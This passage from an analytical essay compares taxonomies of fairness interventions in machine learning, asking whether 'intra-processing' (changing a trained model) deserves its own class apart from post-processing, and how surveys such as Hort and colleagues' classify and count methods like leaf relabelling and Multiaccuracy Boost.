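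The 2016 tutorial grouped both of Hajian's later strategies under post-processing. Its slides show four parts of the process (data, algorithm, model and decision) but name only three kinds of intervention, and they describe the task as transforming the data, the algorithm or the model. A course version of the slides lists three papers under post-processing. One relabels leaves, another changes the patterns extracted by a data mining program, and the third, on reject option classification, changes only decisions.

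Later lists left out the model. Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) say in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* that one can modify the training data, the learning algorithm or "the ensuing decisions themselves". Natesan Ramamurthy and Varshney, from the same team, also worked on IBM's toolkit, and Bellamy and colleagues give nearly the same list of training data, learning algorithm and predictions. But a learning algorithm is the procedure that produces a model, as Žliobaitė explains, and an engineer can change the model's weights without touching that procedure, so a taxonomy based on this list has no category for such changes.

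Hardt and colleagues' method probably encouraged the narrower meaning. It is the only post-processing method d'Alessandro and colleagues describe, and they recommend it when an outside party has to correct a black box. They note that it can work from aggregated data. For yes-or-no decisions, the eight numbers in the lender's table at the start are enough to calculate the four probabilities, so the lender wouldn't have to share any individual applicant's record.

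Some papers kept the broader meaning of post-processing. *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand* (2023) describes it as building a standard model and then adjusting it. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) has a narrow category for removing discrimination from a model's predictions, but includes leaf relabelling in it. *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* (2022) returns to four levels and distinguishes changing a fitted algorithm from changing its final predictions.

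Two papers from 2010 show how much the boundaries differ between taxonomies. Calders and Verwer present three approaches to naive Bayes, and Kamiran and colleagues present both fair splitting and leaf relabelling. The last row of the table comes from Hort and colleagues' survey of 341 papers.

| Taxonomy | Naive Bayes paper | Decision tree paper |
|---|---|---|
| Hajian's thesis | In-processing; changing the model | In-processing; changing the model |
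| Žliobaitė | Model post-processing | Model post-processing; regularization during training |
| Tutorial slides | In-processing | In-processing; post-processing |
| d'Alessandro and colleagues | In-processing | In-processing |
| Hort and colleagues | All three stages | In-processing; post-processing |

Some of this variation is reasonable, since each paper proposes several methods. Treating the whole decision tree paper as in-processing is harder to justify, because leaf relabelling starts from a finished tree. d'Alessandro and colleagues suggest that data scientists should prefer methods that work with common training software, and give pre-processing and post-processing as examples. Leaf relabelling works with a tree from any standard program, but a reader who followed that advice using their categories would pass over it because it is labelled in-processing.

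### A class of its own, or part of post-processing

Savani and colleagues made intra-processing a fourth class, between in-processing and post-processing. The gap they saw is visible in Bellamy and colleagues' advice on choosing a method, which recommends pre-processing for people who can modify the training data, in-processing for people who can change the learning procedure, and post-processing for people who can only treat the model as a black box. A hospital that has a network's weights but not its training data doesn't fit any of these descriptions.

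Hort and colleagues keep three stages and divide post-processing by what the engineer corrects:

- Input correction changes people's features before the trained model processes them (2 papers).
- Classifier correction changes the trained model (28 papers).
- Output correction changes the predicted labels (26 papers).

They say that classifier correction is what Savani and colleagues called intra-processing. They also list model families, citing one paper on naive Bayes, one on logistic regression, three on decision trees, four on neural networks and one on regression.

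The taxonomy by Hort and colleagues has a place for methods that change a model's weights, but some methods are oddly placed. It lists the methods of Hardt and colleagues and of Pleiss and colleagues under classifier correction, while Savani and colleagues used the same two as examples of post-processing to compare with their own.

The difference may come from the wording of the original paper, in which Hardt and colleagues call their result a "derived predictor". The old model and the added step do form a new classifier together, but the same is true of group thresholds, which Hort and colleagues place under output correction. For equal opportunity, the derived predictor can be just one threshold per group, so the same correction could go under either heading.

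The rule-based method of Pedreschi and others has the opposite problem. Hajian's thesis treats altering the rules' confidences as a change to the model, while Hort and colleagues list the method as output correction. Some of these placements may be deliberate, since Hort and colleagues asked the researchers behind 309 papers to check how the survey described their work.

Method developers don't agree on a label either. The SWiFT and NeuFair papers call their methods post-processing, as do Mehrabi et al., although all three methods change the network. That label makes sense if post-processing means anything done after the original training. Marcinkevičs et al. and Zayed et al. call comparable changes "intra-processing".

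### Timing, access and what changes

Much of the disagreement arises because taxonomies combine three separate tests:

- **Timing:** does the correction happen before, during or after training?
- **Access:** what does the engineer need to see or control?
- **Object:** does the correction alter the data, the model or the decisions?

Hort and colleagues define post-processing by timing, as bias mitigation on trained models, and then subdivide it by object, meaning what the method changes. Bellamy and colleagues define the stages first by object and then by access. Savani and colleagues use both access and object. All three tests lead to the same classification for a method such as reweighting the training data, so a survey's choice of test matters only for methods that the tests classify differently.

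One such case is Multiaccuracy Boost, a 2019 method by Kim and others, which reviewers had asked Savani and colleagues to include in their comparison. It works on a finished classifier in rounds:

1. Compare the classifier's scores with the true labels in a validation set.
2. Train a simple second model to predict the errors from people's features.
3. If the second model finds a pattern, shift the scores to reduce those errors, and go back to the first step. Otherwise, stop.

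Suppose a lender's classifier gives self-employed applicants in one district an average score of 0.30, although half of them would repay. The second model finds that their scores are about 0.20 too low. If each round corrects half of the remaining error, the average rises to 0.40, then 0.45, then 0.475. The algorithm doesn't need the group to be specified in advance or data on anyone's race or sex, but it can find a group only if the features reveal it. The method is also designed to make scores right on average, which doesn't guarantee statistical parity or equalized odds.

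The lender leaves the original classifier's parameters unchanged and adds a series of small corrections to its scores, much as Eberhard and colleagues' adjuster does. This method is post-processing by the definitions used here. Hort and colleagues describe the original classifier as a black box but list the method under classifier correction. They list multicalibration under in-processing, though it is closely related and also corrects predictions one subgroup at a time.

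The table applies the tests to Multiaccuracy Boost and six other cases. The last column follows the definitions used here.

| Case | Timing | Access | Object | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf relabelling | After training | The tree itself | Labels stored in the leaves | Intra-processing |
| Group thresholds | After training | Scores and groups | Decision rule | Post-processing |
| Derived predictor of Hardt and colleagues | After training | Decisions or scores, and groups | Final decisions | Post-processing |
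| Multiaccuracy Boost | After training, with small added models | Scores and features | Scores | Post-processing |
| Last-layer retraining | After training, with further training | The representation and the last layer | Weights of the last layer | Intra-processing |
| In-training method started from a general pretrained network | During training for the task | All the weights | All the weights | In-processing |
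| In-training method started from a finished classifier for the task | After training, with further training | All the weights | All the weights | Intra-processing |

Timing separates these cases poorly because six of the seven happen after training. It is also ambiguous when a network is trained more than once. Suppose a hospital downloads a network that recognises everyday objects and trains it to detect pneumonia, with a penalty for unequal error rates from the start. This is in-processing, because the network has not yet made any predictions about pneumonia to correct. If the hospital first trains the network for pneumonia without the penalty and then continues training with it, the continuation is intra-processing, because a finished pneumonia classifier already exists. The two resulting networks could still be very similar.

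The object test depends on what counts as part of the model. A lender might approve people in group 0 at a score of 0.4 and people in group 1 at 0.6. An engineer could get the same decisions by adding a unit to the end of the network that raises group 0's scores by 0.2, then using a threshold of 0.6 for everyone. Savani and colleagues allow an intra-processing method to add to the weights, so a rule that is post-processing in a separate program is arguably intra-processing once it is in the network file.

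Access is the most reliable of the three because it depends on what the engineer has, not on how they package the result. But access can fall between a black box and the full model. To retrain the last layer, an engineer needs each person's representation but not the weights that produced it. A vendor could supply the representations and keep every weight secret. The hospital would then train its own last layer, and whether it had changed the vendor's model or built a new classifier on top of it would be a matter of definition.

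### Does intra-processing need its own class?

The best reason for a separate class is that it suits organisations that can't retrain a finished model from scratch. Under a three-stage scheme in which post-processing covers only outputs, they would not learn that they can change the model. Hajian's thesis and *Discrimination in machine learning algorithms* both distinguish changes to the model from changes to its predictions without using Savani and colleagues' term, which suggests that the distinction is useful apart from the term.

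A separate class also makes it easier to notice unequal comparisons, such as one between a method that can change every weight and one that sets two thresholds.

The argument against treating intra-processing as a separate class is that it doesn't correspond to a technique. The same update rule can be intra-processing or in-processing, depending on whether the model it starts from is already trained. As more developers build on pretrained networks, it will also get harder to distinguish training a model from correcting one, and intra-processing may end up including most of in-processing.

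The name "intra-processing" is also confusing. "Intra" means "within", roughly what "in" means in "in-processing", but Savani and colleagues use the term for something that comes after in-processing. Language model researchers have since used it in a sense that excludes further training. Hort and colleagues' term "classifier correction" is clearer, and it shows that a subdivision of post-processing can cover the same methods.

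On balance, the distinction between changing a trained model and correcting its outputs is worth keeping, but it matters little whether model changes appear as a fourth class or as a branch of post-processing. A taxonomy causes problems when it leaves changed models out or mixes them with corrected outputs under a single heading.

### Which methods get compared

Researchers often choose their comparisons from a neighbouring category. AI Fairness 360 began with four pre-processing, two in-processing and three post-processing algorithms. Savani and colleagues compared their intra-processing methods with all three of the post-processing algorithms.

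The toolkit's developers had already found weaknesses in all three. In their tests on Adult with race as the protected attribute, the two equalized odds methods made no significant difference to accuracy or fairness. Reject option classification improved fairness considerably but greatly reduced accuracy. Bellamy and colleagues call it a decent choice on average when post-processing is the only option, "although it is brittle". Beating these three is therefore weak evidence about post-processing in general. Multiaccuracy Boost would have been a useful addition because it can use people's features as well as their scores and groups.

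Comparisons are missing in the other direction too, since neither Eberhard and colleagues nor Narla tested an intra-processing method.

### What surveys count

Hort and colleagues conclude that post-processing is less common than pre-processing or in-processing. Of their 341 papers, 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing. These counts add up to 391 because some papers combine several stages.

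The survey lists 28 papers on classifier correction, but judging by its own descriptions, that figure is too high as a count of research on intra-processing. Ten of the papers fit better under output correction. Eight of these are the papers by Hardt and colleagues and by Pleiss and colleagues, or papers that adapt or follow their methods. The other two are Multiaccuracy Boost and Chzhen and colleagues' score matching, which needs only scores and groups. Moving all ten would leave at most 18 papers that change a trained model, or about 5 percent of the survey, and would increase output correction from 26 papers to 36.

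The count of 18 is too low in another respect, because Hort and colleagues included only methods for tabular data and last searched in July 2022. Methods tested only on images or text are missing, so the count includes little work on pruning and fine-tuning image networks. Intra-processing is most useful for image and text models, where retraining a large model takes the most computation.

Surveys of language models that follow Gallegos and colleagues' definition would count different methods and get yet another total. The number of "intra-processing" papers could therefore rise or fall from one survey to the next solely because the surveys define the term differently.

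### Searching by stage

A practitioner who searches for "intra-processing" will find work by Savani and colleagues, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, and Zayed and colleagues, along with language model methods that change no weights. The search could easily miss *SWiFT* and NeuFair, whose developers call them post-processing, as well as leaf relabelling and the naive Bayes edits, which are older than the term. A search for "post-processing" finds many of the missing methods, but mixes them with corrections that need only outputs. A search for "in-processing" finds training methods that an engineer could start from a finished model, as Savani and colleagues did with adversarial training.

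Practitioners can find methods that change a trained model more directly by searching for the operation than for the stage, combining "fairness" with "fine-tuning", "pruning", "relabelling", "repair" or "threshold editing". They still have to read each paper to find out whether the method needs the original training data, the weights, the true labels or each new person's group, because hardly any of that follows from the stage. A hospital that can't ask new patients for their ethnicity could rule out group thresholds, but it would be wrong to rule out all post-processing, because Multiaccuracy Boost doesn't need that information. It also couldn't accept every intra-processing method, since the edited naive Bayes model needs each person's group for every prediction.
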